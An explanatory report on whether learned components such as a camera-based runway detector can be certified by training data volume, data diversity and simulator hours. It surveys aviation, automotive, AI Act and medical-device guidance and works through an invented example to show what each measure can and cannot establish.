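# Certifying safety-critical machine learning components by training data volume, diversity of context and simulator hours

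## What these proposals are and why they were made

Engineers make a learned component by using machine learning to fit its behaviour to data instead of programming it by hand. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices want such components for tasks like finding a runway in a camera image, where hand-written rules work poorly. If a failure could kill people, an authority must first certify the product, which means formally accepting that it meets the safety requirements for its use. The established way of certifying software relies on reading and tracing code, which gives an assessor little evidence when the software is a neural network.

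Some proposals would therefore judge the component by three other measures: how much data the developer trained it on, how varied the contexts in that data were, and how many simulated hours it ran without an anomaly. An anomaly here is a departure from required behaviour that the test plan defined in advance as counting against the component.

### A runway detector and its safety case

In a vision-based landing system, a camera films the approach and software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway lies in the image. The learned part only locates the runway in the image, a task that *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats as detecting a single class of object. This part is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with numerical settings called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's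 outputs on labelled example images come close to the labels.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that one detector was trained on 23,442 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones. The test set held only real images, and the developers had no access to it during training. Engineers use such held-out data only to measure performance, because a network can do well on the images it was trained on and worse on new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between the network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source.

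The detector also needs an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* restricts its detector to runways with distinctive markings, fully visible, in clear daylight without adverse weather, and with only one runway in the approach path. The operational profile describes how often each condition in the domain occurs in real use. A dataset is complete to the degree that it contains every kind of condition in the domain, and representative to the degree that it contains them in the same proportions as real use. A year of ordinary flying, for example, yields a fairly representative dataset that may still be incomplete because it contains no landing into a very low sun. Completeness is partly measured by coverage, the share of a defined list of conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a dataset or test campaign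 contains.

Suppose a developer builds a camera-based runway detector for small aircraft, and a dangerous error is tolerable once in 10,000 landings. The developer has recorded 10,000 landings and has repeated 300 real landings in the simulator.

To get this detector approved, the developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Could We Issue Driving Licenses to Autonomous Vehicles?* (Li, Zhang and Kaloudi, 2018) divides a safety case into the goal, the evidence and the argument that connects them, and says the difficulty is arguing that the evidence is sufficient. In the invented case, the goal is at most one dangerous error in 10,000 landings, and the evidence is the recordings and simulator runs. The developer must argue that this evidence is enough to show the detector meets the goal.

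### Why tracing the code does not help

DO-178C, the foundational standard for airborne software, sorts software into levels from A to E according to how bad a failure would be. Suppose a warning must sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below a set height. In hand-written code, a programmer implements this requirement as an if-statement. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and the line back to the requirement. This tracing checks that every requirement has been implemented and that all the code serves a requirement. Testers then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. Under the strictest coverage criterion, they must also show that each condition, gear and height, can change the outcome on its own. If no requirements-based test reaches a piece of code, that suggests an unintended function or a missing requirement.

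Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined how the standard's objectives apply to a neural network. Tracing fails because the network's behaviour is in its weights, and it isn't practical to map a given weight to a function. Structural coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve. The network's code has very simple control flow, and they cite a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. A well-trained detector and one with random weights could run the same lines and get the same coverage score.

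The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design. This assumption fails for a neural network because the lowest-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself, which the designer can neither derive from the higher-level requirements nor validate against them.

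The ways around this are all narrow. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network can meet the objectives at level D, the lowest level at which the standard demands much, largely because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there. One level up, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, ran two dissimilar networks side by side and blocked the output when the networks disagreed. The part that blocks the output is a runtime monitor, a separate part that watches the component in use and overrides or disengages it when something looks wrong.

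Mathematical proof is another route. Researchers have formally verified safety properties of a network for airborne collision avoidance, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that the computation becomes intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Authorities have begun to write guidance for learned components, but according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Schlichting, 2026), how to produce some of the required evidence is still an open technical problem.

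### When the data are the specification

The deeper difficulty behind the failure of tracing is that nobody can fully specify what a perception component must recognise. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a paper on the road-vehicle safety standard, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) consider how to specify a pedestrian. Rules can capture part of the category (a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall), but people also need examples to pin it down. This difficulty is part of why developers use machine learning for perception, and it leaves the assessor without a full specification to check against.

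The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US science academies, turns this into a general argument. A conventional component has a written functional specification, but "the correct functioning of an ML component is specified by its data", meaning its training examples. Nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs, so this specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, namely that an input between training examples gets a response between their labels. The report acknowledges that it uses "between" informally and that some algorithms make the assumption hard to satisfy. If the invented developer has recordings of clear-sky landings at nine and eleven in the morning, it can reasonably expect a correct answer at ten, but the recordings give it little reason to expect one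 when snow covers half the markings.

Written specifications also have gaps, and many accidents have resulted from them. But a reviewer can read a hand-written rule and work out what it will do in a case its author forgot. With a large network, the reviewer mostly has to run the case to find out.

The runway sign classifier is an example of a specification made of data. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote requirements for the images, specifying three named airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged image files so that a reviewer could trace each requirement to data and back. This restores a kind of traceability, but only as far as the dataset, not to the network's weights. One of the two networks scored 100% average precision on its test set. The test images came from a flight simulator, so the score doesn't show how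 well the network would do on photographs of real signs.

### Three measures and the inference each needs

If data specify the component, it seems natural to regulate the data. The National Academies recommend specifying learned components by the amount of training data and the "dimensions of variability" it must exhibit, which are very close to the proposed measures of volume and diversity. But this recommendation covers only the requirements phase. For verification, they recommend in the same report that a separate team use its own data to measure error rates in each scenario. A rule that granted approval on volume and diversity alone would go well beyond what they recommend.

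*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes shortfalls in all three measures in its list of "defeaters", reasons why an argument for a learned component may fail: too little data, data without adequate diversity, and insufficient data from physical and simulated trials. Any of these shortfalls can defeat a safety case, but a good score on a measure does not by itself show that the case holds. Each measure needs a separate inference to support that conclusion.

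Certifying a component by its volume of training data assumes that a large volume leads to low error. The evidence for this is the learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the amount of training data, which is often regular enough for designers to estimate how much data a target accuracy will take. The curve describes average error on data like the data already collected, so it can't be used to predict distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then deployed where the mix of patients is very different. They add that learning methods tend to achieve low overall error by doing worse on rare cases, so the invented detector could have an excellent average after training on 10,000 recorded landings and still perform badly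 in the few conditions that matter most.

Diversity in the training data has to lead to low error everywhere in the operational design domain. For that to happen, the developer's list must contain every condition that affects the detector, and training on each condition must have made the detector good at handling it. The second requirement can fail unnoticed. In an example from the National Academies' report, a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. More pictures of bears in snow would have increased the volume of data and reinforced the mistake. The first requirement is also a problem because, according to the report, nobody can check before deployment whether the training data vary in all the ways that matter, particularly for the parts that must recognise novel inputs.

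Certifying a component by simulator hours means inferring a low real failure rate from failure-free simulated hours, the test time that one fixed version of the component accumulates without an anomaly. The inference needs enough hours for the target rate, a mix of simulated conditions that matches the operational profile, and tests that would detect any dangerous error that occurs. It also needs simulator credibility, which is evidence that the simulator's results match reality closely enough for the claim they support. In the invented case, that evidence would have to come from the 300 repeated landings.

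Simulator hours are the only one of the three measures based on the finished component's behavior. Volume and diversity describe its training data, and two networks trained on the same data can still behave differently.

### Pilots, hours and simulators

Much of the appeal of approval by experience comes from its similarity to how authorities already license people. Authorities license pilots on the basis of ground school and a check ride, without examining their neurons. In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, Mark Roboff, then chair of the SAE G-34 committee on AI in aviation, compared ground school to the question of whether training data represent the real world, and the check ride to the requirements for simulators and test procedures. Li and colleagues proposed something similar for cars, with "training sufficiency" as one ground for a licence. More recently, in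 *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggested that driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. That may well be right, but people can trust a detector that fails far too often.

Human candidates for a private helicopter licence must log a minimum number of flight hours before they take a skill test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), whose licence-hour provisions apply from 30 April 2028, requires at least 45 hours of flight instruction, including 25 hours with an instructor and 10 hours of supervised solo flight. The solo hours must include a cross-country trip of at least 185 km with full-stop landings at two aerodromes.

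As a statistical sample, 45 hours without a crash would prove almost nothing about an accident rate. The hours are informative because they follow a set syllabus, an instructor and later an examiner watch how the candidate copes, and the candidate is a person. Li and colleagues give the example of a driver who notices the car is taking longer than usual to brake, realises the road is slippery and slows down. Driving tests do not usually check for this ability, because examiners take it to be human nature.

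An assessor cannot assume that what a network learns in one setting will carry over to another. Li and colleagues point out that a car trained on Swedish lane markings may go wrong in Norway, where the dotted line separating lanes is yellow instead of white. Fortune (2015) reported an argument that practice in good conditions would help a teenager drive in rough ones but would not help a driverless car, though it allowed that machine learning could change this. Simulator hours improve a student pilot, but they don't change a detector with fixed weights, so for the detector they can count only as a test. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against talking about AI as if it were a person. It wants engineers to treat AI as an algorithm and not as a copilot, because its malfunctions are notably different from a human's and responsibility stays with the designer.

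The comparison with pilots understates the case for the network in one respect, because a developer can run one fixed version through far more simulated landings than any student will ever fly, and every aircraft with that version carries an identical copy. Simulated hours could then be direct statistical evidence of a failure rate, which they never had to be for pilots. A licensing scheme would still need more than a record of hours. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, describes licensing as promising but says its success depends on explicit safety requirements, formal methods during development, runtime monitoring and periodic recertification of systems that keep learning.

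European regulators have changed how they classify training simulators. Under the outgoing scheme, a device's type and level determined how far pilots could use it for training and testing. The 2026 regulation introduces a "capability signature", which grades each of fourteen features, including motion, visual cueing and weather, as specific to the aircraft, representative, generic or absent. The equivalence table shows that a single level could cover features of different grades, since a level C full flight simulator for aeroplanes rates as specific for motion but only representative for visuals. *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, a guide from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, describes an optional method for choosing a device by the capabilities the training task requires.

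The helicopter rules apply the same principle to hours. A candidate may replace at most 5 of the 25 instructor hours with simulator time. The limit rises to 10 only if at least 5 of the simulator hours are in a device that represents the helicopter type used in the skill test, and the training organisation has shown the authority that this device suits the programme.

A total of clean simulator hours for a runway detector lacks any such qualification by itself, and the pilots' grades cannot supply it because they rate visual cues for training people. An image that works well for a pilot may still differ from a real camera's output in glare, noise or sharpness, and a network may respond to the difference. The invented developer would therefore get no credit just for using a simulator with the top grade on all fourteen features. The developer would still have to compare the detector's outputs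 on the 300 real landings with its outputs on the simulated repeats.

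## Finding out what the authorities ask for

The main rules and standards for learned components don't set a minimum number of training images or simulator hours, whereas European law requires a student helicopter pilot to complete at least 45 hours of instruction. As of December 2026, authorities mostly describe the qualities that data and tests must have and leave the developer to propose and defend an amount.

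The documents also differ in force. A regulation is law, guidance describes what an authority expects to see from applicants, and an industry standard matters mainly when a regulator accepts it or a customer insists on it.

### EASA's working guidance

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) gives the most detailed guidance, and covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that nothing in it guarantees approval. However, EASA can invoke it in an individual certification project and offers it as the reference until formal rules exist. One of its use cases is a visual landing guidance system, which is similar to the invented runway detector.

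EASA's paper adapts the traditional V-shaped development process, in which engineers refine requirements down one side of the V and test against them up the other. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes EASA's W-shaped process as the V with added phases for training, learning assurance and model verification. Each phase has numbered objectives, most of them followed by "anticipated means of compliance", the methods EASA currently expects to accept.

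The developer first lists the parameters of the operational design domain and their ranges. For a camera, these include brightness, contrast, blur from vibration, weather and time of day. Subject experts then review whether the list is correct and complete. This review is important because the later checks on diversity only compare the data with the list.

EASA lets a developer choose narrower ranges for the learned component than for the system around it. The invented developer could therefore exclude snow instead of collecting data on snowy landings. But EASA also asks for requirements for monitoring the domain during operation, so the developer would need a way to detect that the aircraft had flown into the excluded conditions.

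EASA's data quality requirements cover the data's relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy, resolution, protection from corruption, completeness and representativeness, and the independence of the datasets from each other. They set no minimum quantity of data.

### Completeness and representativeness

EASA acknowledges that completeness is hard to assess. It expects developers to work case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement. One suggested method divides the operational design domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counts the data points in each box.

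In the invented case, suppose the developer picks four conditions that stay fixed during a landing, such as sun height and visibility, and divides each into five bands. That makes 625 combinations, with an average of 16 recorded landings each. With six conditions there are 15,625 combinations, so even if each of the 10,000 landings had a different one, 5,625 combinations would have no recorded landings. Some of these may be physically impossible, but the developer would have to show which.

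EASA does not prescribe how many bands to use or how many landings each box needs, so a developer could raise the coverage score by merging bands, without recording another landing. An assessor therefore has to examine why the developer chose that grid before accepting the score. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) identifies providing evidence of completeness as a significant engineering hurdle when the domain has many dimensions.

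According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), EASA's data-verification step must confirm that the test set, too, covers the whole operational design domain with "the necessary level" of completeness and representativeness. The hypothetical developer's test set can only be part of the 10,000 landings, so it will have more empty boxes than the full collection.

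EASA wants representative data, meaning data sampled independently and from the right distribution. For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, the developer can use statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, to compare the dataset with the distribution expected in use. The developer should set the requirements for the test before choosing it, which makes it harder to pick a test just because the data would pass it. EASA warns that such checks may be too shallow for images, because nobody can codify every background.

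The collision-avoidance work checks representativeness one parameter at a time, as a first step before assessing completeness. Used alone, this check could overlook a missing combination of conditions that matters. Suppose a tenth of real landings have a low sun and a tenth have a wet runway. A dataset could match both proportions without containing any landings with both conditions, when glare may be worst. If the two conditions occur independently, about 100 of the invented developer's 10,000 landings should have both.

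For images, EASA also suggests using a function that estimates how probable it is that a dataset came from the intended domain. The developer must show that the function gives a high probability for data from inside the domain and a low one for data from outside. This method needs no labels, so it takes fairly little work, but the developer still has to find data from outside the domain that resemble what the aircraft might meet.

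Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. A condition that occurs once in 5,000 landings would appear about twice in a perfectly representative set of 10,000, which is too few to learn much about it. EASA allows developers to fill such gaps by altering existing images or adding synthetic ones. If the invented developer adds 500 synthetic landings in that condition, the set becomes more complete but less representative. EASA asks developers to attend to both properties in the training, validation and test sets, so the developer has to explain the compromise, for instance by weighting the test results according to the operational profile.

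### Test data and the limits of a formula

Besides the training and test sets, EASA wants a separate validation set, which the developer uses to compare candidate versions of the network. In safety-related applications the test set must share no data point with the other two.

Read literally, that condition is weak for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but show almost the same scene. The invented developer would do better to keep all the frames from a landing together when splitting the data, and better still to hold back some airports entirely.

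A failed test can also increase the amount of data needed. EASA notes that if the developer responds to poor test results by changing the data or the training, the old test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new, independent one. The 10,000 recordings may therefore have to provide enough data for training, validation and more than one round of testing.

The objective that comes closest to a rule on volume asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the generalisation gap is smaller than some value. EASA gives a classic example:

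gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension, d, measures the flexibility of the family of models as the size of the largest set of examples it can fit however they are labelled. The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with a more flexible family of models.

For the invented detector, each landing counts as one example. If we accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails and set d to 1,000, far below a realistic value for a large neural network, the formula guarantees only that the gap is below about 55 percentage points with 10,000 landings. Reducing the gap to the size of the target error rate, one dangerous error in 10,000 landings or 0.01%, would take more than two trillion landings.

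The detector may still be good, since networks often perform far better than such bounds guarantee. EASA acknowledges that for large models these bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it points to bounds calculated from test results, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set on top of the training set. The amount of data the developer needs therefore depends on the method used.

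### Where simulation enters

None of EASA's data and learning objectives requires a specific number of failure-free simulator hours. Simulation appears mainly as a source of synthetic data. EASA says test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the aircraft's normal flight. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, because the high-fidelity model can supply the test data.

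EASA describes tests that target particular difficulties. The developer must check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not upset the output anywhere in the operational design domain. Separate robustness tests cover adverse conditions like snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to make the network fail. A thousand simulated hours of landing in good weather would contribute little to any of these tests.

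The developer must also repeat the main tests on the version that will run in the aircraft, because converting a trained network for different hardware can change its behaviour. The developer would need an argument or new tests to justify counting the original network's failure-free hours towards the converted one.

EASA will not currently accept systems that continue learning in service, and this decision does suit approval by simulator hours. If the network could change after each flight, the simulator hours would have been run on a version no longer in use.

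### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the notice contains detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. In EASA's system, acceptable means of compliance are not binding, and an applicant may propose another way to satisfy the underlying rule.

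These rules are still a proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA says it intends to amend all related certification specifications, so the developer of a runway detector should expect further requirements from the second proposal.

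In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations will have to define the operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They will also need to trace their data, keep the datasets independent and monitor performance in service. EASA gives no minimum quantity there.

It does mention an initial limit on how critical an AI system may be. This could matter more to the invented developer than any requirement on data. If an undetected error could destroy the aircraft, the limit might rule out the design however many landings the developer had recorded. The developer might then have to add a conventional system to check the detector, or have the pilot confirm the detector's output.

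The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter conditions. It told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that AI must meet the same standards as any other aviation system. On that view, a large dataset cannot make up for an opaque network. EASA gives statistical evidence a larger role, though it also asks for explainability and human oversight.

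EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and facts) and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA still listed it as "proposed" on its consultation page in early December.

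The three measures are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error, often in a simulator, so its simulator hours can also be training data. A developer would have to separate the hours the system spent learning from the hours spent testing a fixed version.

The amount of evidence also depends on how the aircraft uses the component. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the reliance placed on the system. A runway detector might therefore need much less evidence as an aid to a pilot who can see the runway than as part of an automatic landing system. The paper also suggested asking applicants whether their validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment.

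In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not bind applicants. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use, and proposes starting with lower-risk applications. The roadmap does not specify a required number of training samples or simulator hours.

The two authorities may eventually rely on the same industry standard, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) described it in June as still in development, with a target date of December 2026. EASA expects to refine its means of compliance as the standard develops. An authority could recognise the published standard as an acceptable route to approval, but publication alone would not make it binding.

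### Road vehicles

Europe has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, a manufacturer must show that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk before the authority accepts the vehicle's design, a step called type approval. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and documentation, and checks the vehicle in track and road tests. Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible.

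The regulation does not specify a volume of training data or a number of simulator hours. It gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for conventional vehicles, but a manufacturer may use a different measure if it can justify the choice. The manufacturer still has to work out how much evidence would show that a system meets the limit.

The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules, known as WP.29, planned a June 2026 vote on a global regulation for automated driving systems. The draft similarly combines a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer with physical tests, simulation and monitoring in service. Like the European regulation, it leaves the manufacturer to justify how much training data and simulation it used. A UN regulation of this kind binds only the countries that choose to apply it.

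Two voluntary documents deal more directly with how to build that argument. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive requirements for their datasets from the component's safety requirements, then check the data against them. For a pedestrian detector, the developer might start with the danger of missing a child at dusk and work out from it which images the dataset needs and how many.

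UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address, including training data and the validity of simulations. It sets no pass mark and no minimum distance or time for testing. This suits products as different as a delivery robot and a lorry, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how good the assessor is. Two developers could follow the standard with very different amounts of evidence, and an assessor would have to judge whether each developer's evidence supports its claims.

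### The AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the binding texts. Article 10 requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Providers have to assess whether they have enough suitable data and identify any gaps, but the article sets no minimum amount.

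These obligations do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products covered by Annex I. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the dates.

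One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. If a provider follows such a standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. So no harmonised standard yet defines when a dataset is "sufficiently representative".

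The Act applies to the runway detector indirectly. Legislators left the detailed requirements for aviation to the sector's own rules, which must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to a similar arrangement because applying two sets of rules together might have created overlaps.

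The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the new wording, described in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), functions that only assist users do not automatically face high-risk obligations if their failure poses no health or safety risk. A runway detector labelled "pilot assistance" would not qualify for this exception if pilots relied on it and its errors could cause a crash.

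In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled software in medical devices. FDA guidance is not binding. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the size and sources of their training and test data, show how the data represent the intended patients, keep the test data independent and report performance for relevant subgroups. It also asks them to justify their sample size, but sets no general minimum.

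Subgroup results can show that a device performs badly on older patients even though its training data included plenty of them. The invented developer could likewise report an error rate for landings into low sun, if the test set contained enough such landings to give a meaningful rate.

### The three measures side by side

| Document | Status and force | Volume of training data | Diversity of contexts | Simulation |
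|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance; Issue 03 proposed | No minimum; asks for generalisation bounds | Completeness and representativeness across the domain | No required hours; synthetic data can supplement real data |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules; not in force | No minimum in EASA's public account | Data must represent operating conditions | No required hours in EASA's public account |
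| FAA roadmap | Plan; not binding | No minimum | No set measure | No required hours |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | In development in June 2026 | Awaiting final text | Awaiting final text | Awaiting final text |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Binding | No minimum | Scenarios relevant to the vehicle's domain | Allowed if credible; no required hours |
| UN automated-driving regulation | WP.29 vote planned for June 2026 | No minimum in the draft | Scenarios relevant to the vehicle's domain | Allowed if credible; no required hours |
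| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Developer derives it from safety requirements | Developer derives it from safety requirements | No required hours |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Developer justifies it | Developer justifies it | Developer justifies its validity and extent |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider assesses the quantity needed | Sufficiently representative of the intended setting | No required hours |
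| FDA draft guidance | Draft of January 2025; not binding | Manufacturer reports and justifies it | Representative patients and subgroup results | No required hours |

A fixed minimum would be easier to audit and would let a small company plan its costs. But it would be wrong for most products, since a detector limited to clear daylight needs different data from one that must work in snow. It would also encourage developers to collect whatever was cheapest until they reached the total. Leaving the amount open avoids this, but the developer may learn only late in the project that the authority considers the evidence insufficient.

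EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges partly to avoid such surprises. The hypothetical developer could take the 10,000 recordings and 300 simulated repeats to the authority and ask how much credit it would give for them. If the answer is disappointing, the developer can collect more evidence, restrict the detector to conditions that the recordings cover well, or redesign the system to depend less on the detector. The developer needs to know how often the detector is allowed to fail before choosing between these options.

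## Setting the failure rate the component must meet

Whether 10,000 recorded landings are enough depends on how often the detector is allowed to fail. Aviation authorities have long set failure limits for aircraft systems, but engineers do not assign a failure rate to the software inside those systems. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a research report by engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and others, explains that safety assessments treat software only qualitatively. Engineers assume that a strict enough development process keeps dangerous design errors out.

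The same engineers concluded that nobody could yet justify that assumption for learned components. A learned component will make some errors however carefully its developer works, so the developer has to determine from the surrounding system how many errors are tolerable.

### Targets for whole systems

For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. A "catastrophic" failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for a "major" one, which significantly reduces safety margins.

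The billion-hour figure came from dividing up a larger allowance. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. That left one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

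Because of this history, the FAA does not treat the figure as a goal for accident rates. A calculated rate of one in a billion is also not sufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) provides separate guidance for small aeroplanes and divides them into classes. A stricter limit on the failure rate doesn't always make these aeroplanes safer, because it can make useful safety equipment too expensive for owners to fit.

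IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, has four "safety integrity levels". Each level has one range of failure rates for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
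| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware faults and rely on prescribed development methods to control software mistakes. A low measured error rate alone would therefore not qualify a learned component for one of these levels.

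For cars, people often use human drivers as the benchmark. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimated in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that there were 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, or about one every 98 million miles.

### From the system to the detector

None of these figures directly gives the error rate allowed for a camera's neural network. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* shows how engineers derived one for a real runway detector. They defined the operational design domain, listed the ways each aircraft function could fail and rated how severe each would be. They then used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard, to work out what the detector had to achieve.

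Their illustrative table allows the detector to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. It classes a miss as a major failure, for which the FAA's limit for large aeroplanes is about ten times stricter. Another developer should therefore check which aircraft and consequences the number applies to before copying it.

In the invented case, the hazard is misleading guidance, meaning that the system reports a wrong position without a warning. Suppose this is tolerable once in a million landings, and a runtime monitor catches 99 of every 100 dangerous errors the detector makes. Then:

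rate of misleading guidance = rate of dangerous detector errors × share of those errors the monitor misses

1 in 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000 × 1 in 100

The detector may therefore make a dangerous error once in 10,000 landings. Without the monitor, the limit would be once in a million, which is a hundred times stricter and would take far more testing to demonstrate. The National Academies describe the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the component's error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design.

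The example is lenient because it assigns the entire allowance to the detector, although a damaged camera or a mistake in the position calculation could also produce misleading guidance. If the developer reserved half the allowance for such causes, the detector could err only once in 20,000 landings.

A pilot looking out of the window is another safeguard, but is hard to include in the equation. The FAA lets applicants take credit for a pilot's response to a failure if the response requires no exceptional skill. However, the agency does not consider quantifying crew errors feasible, so the developer would struggle to defend a claim that pilots notice nine out of ten wrong positions.

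### When the monitor fails on the same inputs

The multiplication works only if the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the dangerous errors the detector actually makes. A monitor might catch 99% of faults that engineers insert at random but miss most errors caused by glare, because the glare also spoils the image the monitor is checking.

Suppose 5% of the hypothetical detector's dangerous errors come from glare that also makes the monitor fail, and the monitor catches 99% of the rest. The monitor then misses about 6% of all dangerous errors, so misleading guidance occurs about six times in a million landings. Bringing this back to once in a million would require the detector to make dangerous errors only about once in 60,000 landings.

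The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. It lists shared sensors, design errors and events outside the aircraft among the possible common causes. If glare could defeat a detector and its monitor at the same time on a large aeroplane, the pair might therefore break the rule against catastrophic single failures, even if each worked very well on its own.

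AVSI recommends keeping the monitor separate from the learned system, with its own sensors, power and computing hardware. The real runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements* has a health monitor that checks whether the network is confident, whether the runway's corners fit together geometrically and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. These checks all depend on the same camera image, so a steady, confident mistake could pass them. The wider system also compares the result with satellite navigation and radio landing guidance, which glare does not affect.

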